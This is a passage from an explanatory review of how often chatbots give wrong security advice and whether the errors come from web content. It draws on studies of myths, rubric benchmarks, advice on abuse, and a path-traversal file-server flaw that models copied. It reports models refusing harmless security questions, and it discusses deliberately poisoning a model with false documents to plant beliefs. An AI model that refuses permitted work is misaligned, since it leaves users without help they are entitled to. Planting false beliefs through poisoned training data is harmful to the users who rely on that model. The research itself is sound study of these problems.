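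Krestnikov tested the idea with mathematics problems and found that a model favored correct solutions over random errors but not over consistent ones. In the main experiment, each problem appeared in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%. When all the errors for a type of problem followed a single false rule, the figure was 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

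Earlier work made the advantage look larger by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. On that measure, the same 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct answer 87% of the time, largely because the probability of an error was split among different wrong answers. The first version of Krestnikov's paper relied on such comparisons, and the revised version withdraws several of its conclusions. Larger size didn't help much either. In a separate set of models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct answer's advantage over random errors stayed between about four and seven points, and it still had no advantage over a consistent false rule.

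Models also preferred consistent errors more often when those errors were more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, they preferred it in 90%. Models slightly preferred the correct answer over one false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. The models were tiny by current standards and had learned only arithmetic, so they had little other knowledge that could conflict with a false claim.

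In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a model that did have such knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B, by training it on documents that presented a false claim as fact. The model learned plausible false claims and applied them. For example, after learning that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, it used the wrong temperature in related tasks. Models trained in this way usually defended their false beliefs when challenged. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were less robust. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Larger models learned false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

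Slocum and colleagues deliberately wrote false documents, as an attacker might to poison training data. Ordinary bad advice is a different problem because it builds up without anyone trying to mislead a model.

General knowledge can therefore help a model resist absurd claims, but most security misconceptions are not absurd. The rule that passwords should be changed on a schedule had a sensible rationale and decades of official support, and almost everyone stated it the same way. A garbled forum answer has none of these advantages. If the experimental results also apply to security advice, models are likely to repeat withdrawn official rules more often than one-off mistakes.

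## How often do chatbots give wrong security advice, and about what?

Published failure rates for chatbots' security advice range from 2% to 81%. Much of the difference arises because researchers asked different models different questions and disagreed about what counts as a good answer. In the study that counted errors by type, the most common mistake was sending people to menus and settings that had moved or had never existed. Older chatbots also repeated withdrawn password rules and the false belief that HTTPS makes a site trustworthy, as the experiments on repetition would suggest.

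### Agreeing with a myth

In *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) tested ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 122 popular misconceptions about security and privacy. They collected the misconceptions, such as "Websites that use HTTPS are trustworthy," from academic studies of what ordinary people believe. Over two days in March 2023, they presented each one to both chatbots as a claim the user had heard and asked whether it was true. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies by whether they rejected the claim, supported it, partly supported it or took no position.

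When asked once about each claim, Bard supported 26.2% of them and ChatGPT 16.4%, an average of 21.3%. ChatGPT's lower rate doesn't make it the better adviser, because it also rejected slightly fewer of the claims (70.5%, against 72.1% for Bard) and more often declined to take a position.

Chen and colleagues also report an error rate of 32.6%, which is the share of misconceptions that a chatbot supported at least once in five replies. It comes from two further experiments, one that repeated the question in the same words and one that added four paraphrases to the original. Counting an error if any of the five replies is wrong raises the rate even if the chatbot does no worse on the later tries. For example, a chatbot that supports a certain misconception one time in ten has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of supporting it at least once in five tries. The chance that any one user got a wrong answer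 was therefore lower than 32.6%.

Rewording itself raised the average error rate, from about 29% when the wording stayed the same to about 36% with paraphrases. The two experiments can be compared directly because they used the same rule and the same number of replies. The increase fits the earlier point that the wording of a question can lead a chatbot to repeat either a myth or its correction.

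The chatbots did poorly on legal questions. When asked once about each misconception, ChatGPT supported six of the 14 about privacy law but only one of the 21 about malware and device security. On some legal items, the chatbots confused "unambiguous" consent, which European law generally requires, with "explicit" consent, which is a stricter standard. That mistake probably has more to do with legal vocabulary than with bad security advice on the web.

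The test also contained only false claims, so a chatbot that answered "no" to everything would have had a perfect score. About 3% of ChatGPT's replies counted as correct even though they agreed with the claim before contradicting it, which could mislead a hurried reader who stopped at the first line. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly useful as a record of how early chatbots performed.

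### Wrong menus and old passwords

A list of known myths can only turn up known myths. Prakash, Lee and colleagues, in the study of 900 questions that supplied many of the earlier examples, asked open questions and read whatever came back. The questions covered seven areas of security, according to NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, a summary of the group's work. The researchers judged 73% of the answers from a GPT-4-era model accurate and 68% thorough. They also counted recurring errors:

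| Error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Steps through menus or settings that were invented or out of date | 169 |
| Password rules that current guidance rejects | 65 |
| A relevant threat left out | 34 |
| A product credited with more protection than it gives | 19 |
| HTTPS treated as proof that a site is safe | 15 |

The VPN, mentioned earlier as supposed protection against phishing, is one of the oversold products. It would send a victim's password to the fake website just as reliably as an ordinary connection would.

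Wrong menu steps outnumber the other four kinds of error combined. They have at least two possible origins other than web myths. A help page may have been right when it was written and become outdated when the company redesigned the app. Such errors do come from the web, but from pages written in good faith, often official ones, that a filter for bad advice would not target. Or the model may have made up a plausible path, such as Settings, then Security, then Devices, that no version of the app ever had. The count of 169 includes both kinds, so it can't show how many of these errors came from the web.

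The outdated password rules, the oversold products and the belief about HTTPS look most like widely repeated web advice. Together they account for 99 cases, about two-thirds of which involve the password rules. That is roughly what one would expect if models keep repeating official rules that have been withdrawn. The evidence is weak, though, because the number of errors on a subject also depends on how many questions the researchers asked about it.

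The most frequent error is probably not the most harmful one. Someone who can't find the button a chatbot described knows that something is wrong and can look elsewhere, although the delay could be harmful if an intruder is in the account. But nothing similar alerts a person who trusts the lock icon on a fraudulent website.

Prakash, Lee and colleagues also found faults that an accuracy score doesn't measure. The models refused to answer some harmless security questions, apparently because of their safety rules. Other replies opened with praise for the question or with definitions the user probably already knew. People judged the answers, which makes the results easier to trust than automatic grades but expensive to repeat for each new model.

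### Scoring a whole reply

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) is a test that anyone can rerun. The researchers took 450 questions from Reddit posts, 50 on each of nine subjects such as scams, harassment and lost accounts, and reworded them to protect the people who had posted them. For each question, experts with more than ten years' experience prepared a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should contain or avoid. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question five times, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the 40,500 replies with the rubrics.

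One of the questions concerns Tor, a network that hides which websites a person visits. Some governments block it, so Tor also has unlisted entry points, known as bridges. The user asks how a bridge can conceal the use of Tor when a government could simply request one too. The rubric has five factual points, worth 21 in all. A reply earns points for each correct statement it makes and for each false statement it avoids. Here is how three invented replies would score:

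| Point in the rubric | Available | Partly complete reply | Mistaken reply | Empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that collecting a full list of bridges is slow or difficult | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says that extra software can disguise Tor traffic | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Says that governments can obtain and block bridges | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Avoids saying that governments can easily block all bridges | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
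| Avoids saying that bridges do not conceal the use of Tor | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **21** | **16 (76%)** | **3 (14%)** | **8 (38%)** |

The mistaken reply scores lower than the empty one, which seems right for security advice. But the empty reply still gets 38%, so the score doesn't measure what percentage of a reply is correct. Every rubric also includes points for presentation, such as putting the most important information first and not giving the user too many things to do.

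In a second example from Meiklejohn and colleagues, one reply scored 55.8% despite getting the central point wrong. The user destroys sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted folder and then shredding the folder, and asks whether all of this is necessary. The method fails at the first step, because moving a file into the folder can leave a recoverable copy of the original outside it. The reply called the method thorough and suitable for medical or legal records. More than half of its points were for avoiding faults such as unprofessional language. It also earned three points for putting the most important information first, although that information was its mistaken verdict.

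The average score across all models was 82%, and 14% of the replies scored below 65%. That is about one reply in seven, though Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it as roughly one in ten. About 7% of GPT 5.0's replies scored below 65%, compared with about 36% of the older Qwen 3's. GPT 5.0 also had the highest average score, at 87%.

Each model also made some of the statements that the experts had listed as harmful or misleading, from 7% of them for GPT 5.0 and two other models to 13% for Grok 4.20. These are percentages of listed statements, not of replies, and a rubric can list several, so they don't show how many users would have received a harmful answer.

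The models did best on scams, averaging 88%, and worst on moderation tools (ways to report, block or remove content), averaging 77%. They averaged 79% on questions about privacy tools such as VPNs and Tor. Part of the reason for the difference may be that official bodies, banks and newspapers all publish similar warnings about scams, while removing a video from a particular platform depends on that company's current procedures. The researchers did not test this explanation.

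On 7% of the questions, all 18 models averaged below 65%. Those questions may have been hard, or the experts may have asked for something that few people would think to mention. The low scores, like the coding mistakes that models shared, therefore do not establish a common source on the web.

Newer versions were barely better, except for Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored 16 percentage points higher than Qwen 3. Within a model family, the score usually changed by −3 to +2 points from one version to the next. Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4. Larger models had little advantage over smaller ones in the same family.

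These results can't show whether chatbots have stopped inventing menu steps, the most common error in the earlier study. Because apps change quickly, Meiklejohn and colleagues left out questions whose correct answer depended on the version of an app or operating system. That was sensible for a test meant to last, but it excluded many of the questions most likely to produce this error.

The scores also reflect some judgements that other experts might not share. For example, the researchers object to replies that tell users to shame a company on social media or write to a named executive, because this can't work for everyone. A person who has lost an account might still welcome the suggestion. Seven of the eight researchers work at Google, and a Google model did the grading, though Google's models did not rank first. The automatic scores closely matched the experts' scores on factual points,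 with a correlation of 0.96 (1 is a perfect match), but less closely on presentation, at 0.78.

### Checklists that models write and grade

Kim and colleagues got more encouraging results from prompts that people had typed into a chatbot. They picked 270 prompts from the WildChat collection that asked for advice, 30 in each of nine subjects, and ran each one ten times on five models. They scored the replies from 1 to 10 and counted 7 or more as good.

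| Model | Share of prompts with an average score of at least 7 |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94% |
| Claude 4.7 | 91% |
| Qwen 3 | 77% |
| Llama 4 | 47% |

Each prompt's score is an average over ten runs, so a prompt can count as good even if one or two replies were poor. The three commercial models could search the web and reason at length before answering, which makes it hard to tell how much of their lead comes from better training.

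Factual mistakes were the most common reason for very low scores, particularly when a question depended on one precise fact. Llama 4, for example, wrongly stated that Google Workspace can delete inactive accounts automatically. It also mistook "dox", which means publishing someone's private details, for the antibiotic doxycycline. The Google error concerns what a product does, so it is closer to a wrong menu step than to a myth. Other replies lost points for helping with requests they should have refused under the checklist, such as getting around a school's website block, so the score measures agreement with a policy as well as accuracy.

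Good average scores could hide contradictions between replies. When a user asked whether HTTPS meant that a site was safe, one reply from Claude 4.7 said that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and that the site really is the domain it claims to be. According to another, it guarantees only encryption. The first is closer to the truth, because the site's certificate authenticates its domain name. But both replies firmly rejected the myth that HTTPS makes a site safe, and warned that most phishing sites now use it. They disagreed over a technical detail, which is a much smaller problem than telling people to trust the lock icon.

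Consistent answers are not necessarily good, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Llama 4 gave consistent answers on 97.4% of the prompts, the highest share of the five models, but had the lowest scores.

The study's greatest weakness is its reliance on models to draft the grading criteria and apply them. GPT 5.5-pro and Claude 4.7 each drafted a checklist for every prompt, and two researchers revised and merged the drafts. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7 then graded the replies, including their own. GPT and Gemini each gave their own replies the highest marks, so Kim and colleagues averaged the three graders' scores. This bias is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, since all three graders put Llama 4 last by a wide margin.

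Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all three graders share. Suppose they all believed the outdated advice that people should change their passwords every 90 days. The drafts might then list this as a point in a reply's favour, and a reply that recommended it would score high because the models agreed with one another. A model with web search might well find the current rule, but some of the real checklist items do depend on what the grader knows. One is whether a reply is "factually accurate and free from misleading claims", and another is whether any of the phone apps in a list are fabricated.

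The grader in HelpBench has an easier task. It only has to check whether a reply says that extra software disguises Tor traffic, because experts have already decided that this is correct. But a model wrote first drafts that the experts could start from, so its assumptions may have influenced which points they thought of.

Human review reduces the risk as long as the reviewers know better than the models. The two researchers revised all the checklists and looked at 2,700 of the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. But experts can be out of date too, like the three who called NIST's newer password advice harmful in 2019. Omissions are also harder to notice than errors. Kim and colleagues point out that if a checklist leaves out something important, replies that include it get no credit and the scores will be too low. Scores can also be too high, because replies that leave out the same vital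 step as the checklist lose nothing.

### Correct advice that puts someone in danger

Changing a password or deleting a tracking app is standard advice after a stranger breaks into an account or phone. These steps can be dangerous when the intruder is a violent partner, who will notice the loss of access and may retaliate. Deleting the app can also destroy evidence. Researchers call the use of technology to monitor, harass or control someone *technology-facilitated abuse*.

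Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, tested two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for survivors of abuse, Ruth and Aimee. They chose 193 questions from research interviews, Reddit and Quora to cover 17 types of abuse, and two researchers assessed the replies by hand. They judged 81% of the replies ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60% left out a critical safety warning, even though the prompt told the models to put the survivor's safety first.

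The GPT model made some familiar errors. In eight replies about spyware on a phone, it recommended a VPN, but spyware can read messages before the VPN encrypts them. This oversells VPNs in the same way as recommending one against phishing. In three replies about harassment on social media, the model advised changing passwords, which does not stop anyone from sending abuse.

Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues also asked 114 survivors how easily they could act on the replies. Some found them "overwhelmingly long" or said the steps cost too much or needed too much technical skill. Some worried that the advice did not account for how an abuser might react.

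The 81% failure rate is high partly because the researchers counted incomplete replies as failures and chose questions to cover many kinds of abuse, including rare ones. They judged only one reply to each question, but in a real conversation the danger might come up later. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are also old models.

Newer models still give bad security advice. When Meiklejohn and colleagues asked models about removing spyware, most gave technical instructions without mentioning that suddenly removing it could provoke violence. One model told a person hiding from an abuser to visit a shop in disguise, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday."

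Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, compared chatbots with the web itself. They drew 2,797 questions from ten years of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. They searched Google for each question and collected the pages it returned, along with the comments that the original posts had received. They also gathered 250 replies from three general-purpose models and two chatbots for survivors. In the samples they checked by hand for accuracy, they found damaging guidance in:

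- 17.3% of web pages
- 13.3% of Reddit threads
- 19.6% of chatbot replies

This study comes closest to showing whether models' errors resemble the web's, because the researchers judged chatbot answers and web pages by the same standard. The similar error rates are some evidence that chatbots are no safer than a search for people in this situation. But the rates could be similar even if the mistakes were different. The web pages also came from searches on a specialised set of questions, not from a sample of the models' training data.

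HopeChat, a chatbot made for survivors, did worse than the general-purpose models on several measures. Tabassum and colleagues found that every chatbot they studied gave some advice that ignored the risk of escalation.

Removing bad pages from the training data would probably do little to prevent this kind of error. "Change your password" is good advice on most of the pages where it appears, because those pages are written for people facing a distant attacker. The model has to detect that this user's attacker may live in the same house, and either check with the user or change the order of the steps.

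### Why the rates do not form a trend

Set side by side, the headline results look like measurements of one thing:

| Study | Models | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ChatGPT and Bard in March 2023 | Supporting a misconception when asked once | 21.3% |
| Prakash, Lee and colleagues | A GPT-4-era model | An answer that was not accurate | 27% |
| Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Ruth and Aimee | An ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete reply about abuse | 81% |
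| Meiklejohn and colleagues | 18 models, including GPT 5.3 | A score below 65% | 14% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT 5.5 | An average score below 7 out of 10 | 2% |
| Tabassum and colleagues | Three general models and two for survivors | Damaging guidance about abuse | 19.6% |

The 27%, 14% and 2% in this table come from different tests, and a single reply could pass one and fail another, so they don't show that errors have nearly disappeared. Suppose someone's email account has been hijacked, and a chatbot correctly tells them to change the password and turn on two-factor authentication but doesn't mention signing the intruder out. Chen and colleagues would find no fault with this reply, because it supports no myth. Prakash, Lee and colleagues could call it accurate but not thorough. On a rubric it might score 75% or 50%, depending on how many points the experts gave to the missing step. If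 the intruder were an abusive partner, the reply could count as incomplete and unsafe.

The questions differ as much as the standards do. It is easier to judge whether a claim is true than to advise someone on how to deal with a stalker, and questions about ordinary privacy settings are easier than a set chosen to cover 17 types of abuse. The last rate for an ordinary set of questions, 2%, is also for the best of five models with web search turned on. Llama 4 failed on 53% of the same prompts, and using that rate instead would suggest that chatbots had become much worse since 2023.

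Comparisons within a study are safer. Meiklejohn and colleagues asked successive versions of the same models the same questions and found almost no improvement in most model families, although Qwen had caught up with the others. Most of these versions already scored around 80% or more, so they had little room to improve on the easier questions. Scores differed more between models than between versions of the same model. Judging by Llama 4's scores, a person using a weak open model in 2026 could still get poor advice on about half of their questions.

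The best-known myths also seem to have faded. The two replies about HTTPS in 2026 explained at length why the lock icon does not prove that a site is honest, whereas earlier models sometimes treated it as proof of safety. However, those replies came from putting one question to one model. The errors in the newer studies more often concern the details of a product, a hidden flaw in the user's method or a danger in the user's circumstances. Well-known myths would plausibly fade first, because the web also contains many corrections to them and developers can easily test for them.

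Confirming this would require rerunning the older questions. Chen and colleagues published their 122 misconceptions, so a researcher could put them to current models under the original rules, preferably with some true claims mixed in. But the published questions may since have entered the training data, and a model could then do well on them without being any better at similar questions it had not seen. The newest models named in these studies date from spring 2026, and companies have released others since, so even the most recent rates may not describe the chatbots people use now.

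## Can a model's security errors be traced to particular web content?

Nobody has yet shown that particular web pages cause a chatbot to give a particular piece of bad security advice. The closest case involves code: programmers copied a flawed example for about fifteen years, and chatbots now write programs with the same flaw. The resemblance is well supported, but it doesn't establish that the copied example caused the chatbots' errors. For written advice, researchers have had little evidence of the source beyond how the answers sound.

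### Answers that sound like advertising

Prakash and colleagues suspected that marketing outweighs paywalled security research in the training data, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the data. They based this suspicion partly on the wording of the answers, one of which described Dashlane, a password manager, as having "earned the trust of millions of users worldwide."

Some of the omissions fit the guess too. When GPT discussed products with a history of break-ins, such as the password manager LastPass, it didn't mention them. None of the three models suggested judging a VPN company by how it had handled past incidents. A sales page would probably leave out the same things, but so might a short, honest guide for beginners. Prakash and colleagues did not systematically compare the answers with either kind of page.

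NIST's password guidelines are free to read, but the models still recommended changing passwords regularly. Paywalls are therefore a poor explanation for the most common myths, the old password rules. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that authoritative sources cover these questions well, so the right information may have been in the models' training data but had too little influence on their answers.

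Every type of error the researchers found in GPT's answers also appeared in Llama's and Gemini's. Shared training text could explain this. However, the researchers checked Llama and Gemini only on the 172 questions that GPT had answered imperfectly, so they can't say how common the errors were in those models overall. They advise developers to use less marketing text and more research, but they haven't tested whether this would help.

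### Sources that chatbots name afterwards

Asking a chatbot for its sources may not show where an error came from. In their 2023 test of misconceptions, Chen and colleagues followed up by asking for the web addresses of the sources. ChatGPT supplied 946 addresses, but about two-thirds were invalid, meaning the researchers could find neither a working page nor an archived copy. Bard refused every such request, though it sometimes displayed sources next to its original answer. About a fifth of those 66 addresses were invalid.

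The researchers then read all 20 valid pages that Bard had offered in support of wrong answers and a third of those that ChatGPT had offered.

| What the page contained | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 10% | 9.5% |
| Correct information that the chatbot had missed | 25% | 23.8% |
| Only general information on the subject | 35% | 54.8% |
| Little or nothing on the subject | 30% | 11.9% |

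For Bard, 10% means two pages. More than twice as many pages contained the correction as contained the error. ChatGPT, for example, agreed that private browsing deletes any bookmarks the user saves, but cited a Mozilla help page that explains the opposite. Another answer, about whether a VPN hides browsing history from family members, cited an article about online casinos tracking their visitors.

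The false and generic pages are weak evidence that the training data were flawed or not specialised enough, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret them. A language model keeps no record of which documents it learned each thing from. When asked for a source, it generates a plausible address the same way it generates any other text, which would explain why so many of ChatGPT's addresses did not lead to a page. A real address shows only that the model connects it with the subject. Bard had access to the web, so its sources may be pages it found during the conversation rather than pages it had learned from.

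### A flawed example that spread for fifteen years

The best-documented case is in *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025). It concerns a few lines of code that make a simple file server in Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. When a visitor asks for a file, the program adds the requested path to the location of a public folder and sends back whatever it finds there. But a path can include steps that go up a folder, and the program follows them out of the public folder. This is path traversal, the same type of flaw as in Gemini's picture-serving code.

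The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found was a 2010 post on GitHub Gist, a service for sharing short pieces of code. The post was unusually popular, with 543 stars from other users and 204 copies. In 2012, a developer commented that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but someone tested the code and declared it safe. When someone repeated the warning in 2018, they were told they had not understood the issue.

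By then the code had spread. A version appeared in Mozilla's community documentation for developers in 2015 and stayed there until someone fixed it in 2022. The vulnerable version also reached Stack Overflow in late 2015 and was still there when Akhoundali and colleagues wrote their paper. Under another Stack Overflow question, a developer suspected the flaw but could not confirm it, so the code stayed unchanged. One of these pages has had more than 758,000 views. Several Node.js courses also taught the same code.

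People declared the code safe because it appeared to pass their tests. Developers usually test a file server with a web browser or with curl, a common command-line tool for requesting web pages. By default, both remove any steps that go up a folder from an address before sending it, so the server never receives the dangerous request. An attacker can use software that sends the address unchanged. Akhoundali and colleagues believe these misleading tests are the main reason the misunderstanding lasted so long.

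A model's training data drawn from these discussions would have included both the warnings and confident replies from people who had tested the code. Training the model to favor the majority view among developers would not have helped.

To find out how far the pattern had spread, the researchers searched GitHub for its characteristic terms and collected files from 40,546 projects. Static analysis flagged 8,397 files as possibly vulnerable. The researchers ran as many of these as they could in isolation and tried to read a file they had planted outside the public folder, which worked in 1,756 projects. The true number is probably higher, because GitHub limits search results and many programs would not start automatically. When the researchers started 30 popular ones by hand, nine were vulnerable. Maintainers had fixed only 63 projects by publication, so most of the flawed copies were still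 available for later models to learn from.

Akhoundali and colleagues then asked popular chatbots to write a file server without third-party libraries, and attacked the resulting programs. They gave each chatbot every version of the request ten times, which produced 80 programs per version.

| Request | Vulnerable programs, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a file server (no mention of security) | 76 (95%) |
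| Now make that server secure | 42 (52.5%) |
| Write a secure file server | 56 (70%) |

GPT-3.5 and the "balanced" setting of Microsoft's Copilot never produced a secure version. The ban on third-party libraries may have raised the failure rates, since a programmer would often use one for this job.

These results show that a specific flaw, common on the web for years, was also very common in chatbots' code. From this, the researchers conclude that the chatbots "have learned the vulnerable code pattern". This is plausible, but they tested only whether each program could withstand an attack, and did not report how closely the programs matched the 2010 example. Joining a path to a folder and opening the result is the most obvious way to write a file server, so a programmer or a model that had never seen the example could easily make the same mistake.

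At least 34 programs went from vulnerable to secure when the researchers followed up by asking for a secure version, so in those cases the chatbot could write the protection but had left it out. Repeated exposure to code without the protection could explain the omission, but so could a tendency to do no more than the request requires.

Nobody has compared models trained with and without the flawed example and its copies, so the cause remains unproven. The test also covered only one pattern, and the chatbots tested are now old. Even if the web copies caused the errors, Akhoundali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the GitHub projects or the tutorials and forum posts had more influence. The answer would matter to anyone cleaning up the data, because correcting a few popular posts is much easier than finding thousands of projects.

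### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

If models inherit their errors from forum answers, their code should contain many of the same flaws as the forum code when they answer the same questions. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, tested this with security-related Java questions from Stack Overflow. They gave each question to ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, and used static analysis to compare its code with code people posted in reply. After removing code that would not compile, they compared 108 pairs.

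ChatGPT's code contained 248 flaws and the human code 302. The three most common types were the same in both, in the same order: weak encryption or hashing, failure to release resources such as open files, and passwords or keys written directly into the code. But when Hamer and colleagues counted each type of flaw once per piece of code, only 25% of the flaws appeared in both the ChatGPT and the human code in a pair.

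That 25% is a share of all 274 flaws found in either ChatGPT's code or the human code. ChatGPT's code had 158 and the human code had 183, so 67 must have been in both (158 + 183 − 274). The model was therefore not just copying the answer, but those 67 are about 42% of ChatGPT's flaws, a larger overlap than the 25% figure would lead a reader to expect.

Some flaws appeared only in the human code or only in ChatGPT's. Sixteen pieces of human code set up a random number generator badly, but none of ChatGPT's did. ChatGPT wrote eight loops that could run forever, while the human code had none. Hamer and colleagues suggest that a model may dilute individual mistakes by combining many sources, but they did not test this.

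The overlap is hard to judge without knowing how often two people answering the same question make the same mistake. If two human answers also shared about a quarter of their flaws, ChatGPT's overlap with human answers would be no more than expected from another person. The questions could also have caused some of the overlap, since ChatGPT received the full text of each post. Someone who asks how to use an outdated encryption method is likely to get code that uses it, whoever answers.

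Exact copies of a mistake would be better evidence. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code that came before each of 546 known bugs in open-source Java projects and had them write the next line. On average, each model wrote a correct line about 151 times and a buggy one about 149 times. Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the original programmer's mistake, and for GPT-4o 83% were. Earlier, *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's older Codex model was up to twice as likely to reproduce a known simple bug as the known correct code.

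Memorisation is a reasonable explanation for these matches, but a model could also write the same short line independently if it were misled by whatever misled the original programmer. In one example, the code needed the second of two similar objects, and GPT-3.5 used the first, just as the programmer had. Testing a model on bugs written after its training ended would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the model could not have memorised them. The bugs in these matches were also ordinary ones rather than security flaws.

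### Searching the training text

When a model's training data is open, researchers can search it for text that an answer may have come from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. It finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longer and more unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. For one OLMo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds.

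The tool searches post-training data as well as web pages. Liu and colleagues used it to trace one step of a mathematics answer to a post-training example. It could also show whether a stock phrase about passwords appears in the examples used to train the model as an assistant. No published study appears to have used the tool on security advice.

Liu and colleagues' text-matching tool would have trouble with the most widespread myths. A phrase like "letters, numbers and symbols" probably appears on a huge number of web pages, so ten documents chosen at random would reveal little about which pages influenced the answer. If the model reworded the advice, the tool would find no match. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating matches as causes of the answer.

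Exact matching is even less reliable for code, because a model can keep the structure of a program and change all the names in it. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that tolerates such changes. It first picks the 100 most similar pieces of code from a collection, then compares them in detail. They designed it for questions of authorship and licensing. They tested it on fragments taken from the collection, some with altered names, rather than on code that a model had written. They left out more heavily rewritten code because it may not have a single source. They also state that a match does not establish that the model memorised the code.

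*Influence functions* come closer to the question of cause. They estimate how a model's answer would change if developers removed one document from the training data and trained the model again. Repeating the training for every document would be impossibly expensive, so researchers approximate the result with a score:

influence(*z*, *a*) = ∇L(*a*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here *z* is a training document and *a* is the answer. L is the loss, as before, and each ∇L describes how the loss on one text responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the average loss, which the formula uses to estimate how far the parameters would move. A high score means learning from the document made the answer more likely.

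Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such scores against actual retraining. They trained one model with all the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and another without them, to confirm that the first model had learned the fact or pattern from those sentences. They then tested whether three versions of the method gave the same sentences high scores. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern itself. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text.

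*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that documents stating a fact are not necessarily the ones that most affect a model's answer about it. Many influential documents instead gave the model more general information, such as which names are common. The two groups became more alike as models grew and trained on more text. If security advice works the same way, a page that recommends monthly password changes might affect a model's answer less than pages that never mention the subject.

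Because the formula considers one document at a time, it can also miss the effect of a group, as Sindlinger and colleagues note. This matters for common myths. If 10,000 pages recommend monthly password changes, removing any one of them will hardly alter the answer. Each page could have a score near zero even if the 10,000 together were entirely responsible.

### Other explanations for the same errors

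*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats it as established that models inherit security errors from their training text, citing an analysis of about 331,000 C programs in which nine models made broadly the same mistakes. But models would also make the same mistakes if they all tended to write the simplest code that works.

*Broken by Default* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a common omission in C code. C programs often calculate how much memory they need, and a very large number can make the calculation overflow and produce a much smaller result. According to the paper, most C code on the web does not guard against this, and neither did the models, even when told to. The paper suggests "a training data effect". Yet the models detected 70 of 89 flaws (79%) when they reviewed their own programs, so they often had knowledge that they did not use when writing. Either a habit learned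 from the web or a preference for short programs could explain this.

A single bad example in a prompt seems to have little effect. *SoK* (2025) describes an experiment with 200 functions in which the prompt contained either a vulnerable function or its corrected version. The models mostly did not copy the flaws, and they reproduced no fewer flaws when given the corrected versions. This result may not apply to training, where the same flaw can be repeated thousands of times.

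At least four other explanations can produce errors that look as if they came from bad web pages, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model learned the error from flawed examples | Correcting those examples in the training data, and changing nothing else, makes the error rarer |
| It lacks the relevant knowledge | It also misses the flaw when asked to check for it, and improves when the prompt supplies the missing fact |
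| Its knowledge is outdated | The answer matches an earlier version of the rule or app, and models with newer training data make the error less often |
| It invented the answer | The answer matches no version that ever existed, and often changes when the user asks again |
| It chose the shortest code that works | The error becomes rare when the secure version is just as short, even if most published examples are insecure |

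The same kind of error can have more than one explanation. Prakash and colleagues, for example, suspected that both outdated knowledge and invention led to wrong menu steps. Gemini told users to open Safari's "Preferences" menu, which has since been renamed. Old Apple help pages could confirm that this answer was once correct. GPT gave email addresses in six replies, and none of the addresses worked. Archived pages might show whether they had ever existed.

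Researchers do not appear to have tested the preference for short code directly. The earlier YAML experiment offers some evidence for it, since the flaw disappeared in languages where the usual tool was safe by default. But each language also has its own tutorials, so differences in the web examples could also explain the result.

The Node.js file server would make a good test. Researchers could replace the flawed example and its copies in an open corpus with secure versions, train one model on the original corpus and another on the modified one, and ask both for a file server. Deleting the flawed copies would be less informative because the second model would also see fewer file servers overall. The same problem affects the experiments, discussed later, that remove flawed code from training data. Researchers could also vary the length of the secure replacements. If models learned a short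 safe version but still left out the protection when it took five extra lines, the flawed examples could not fully explain the error.

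## How often is code written by models vulnerable, and has that changed?

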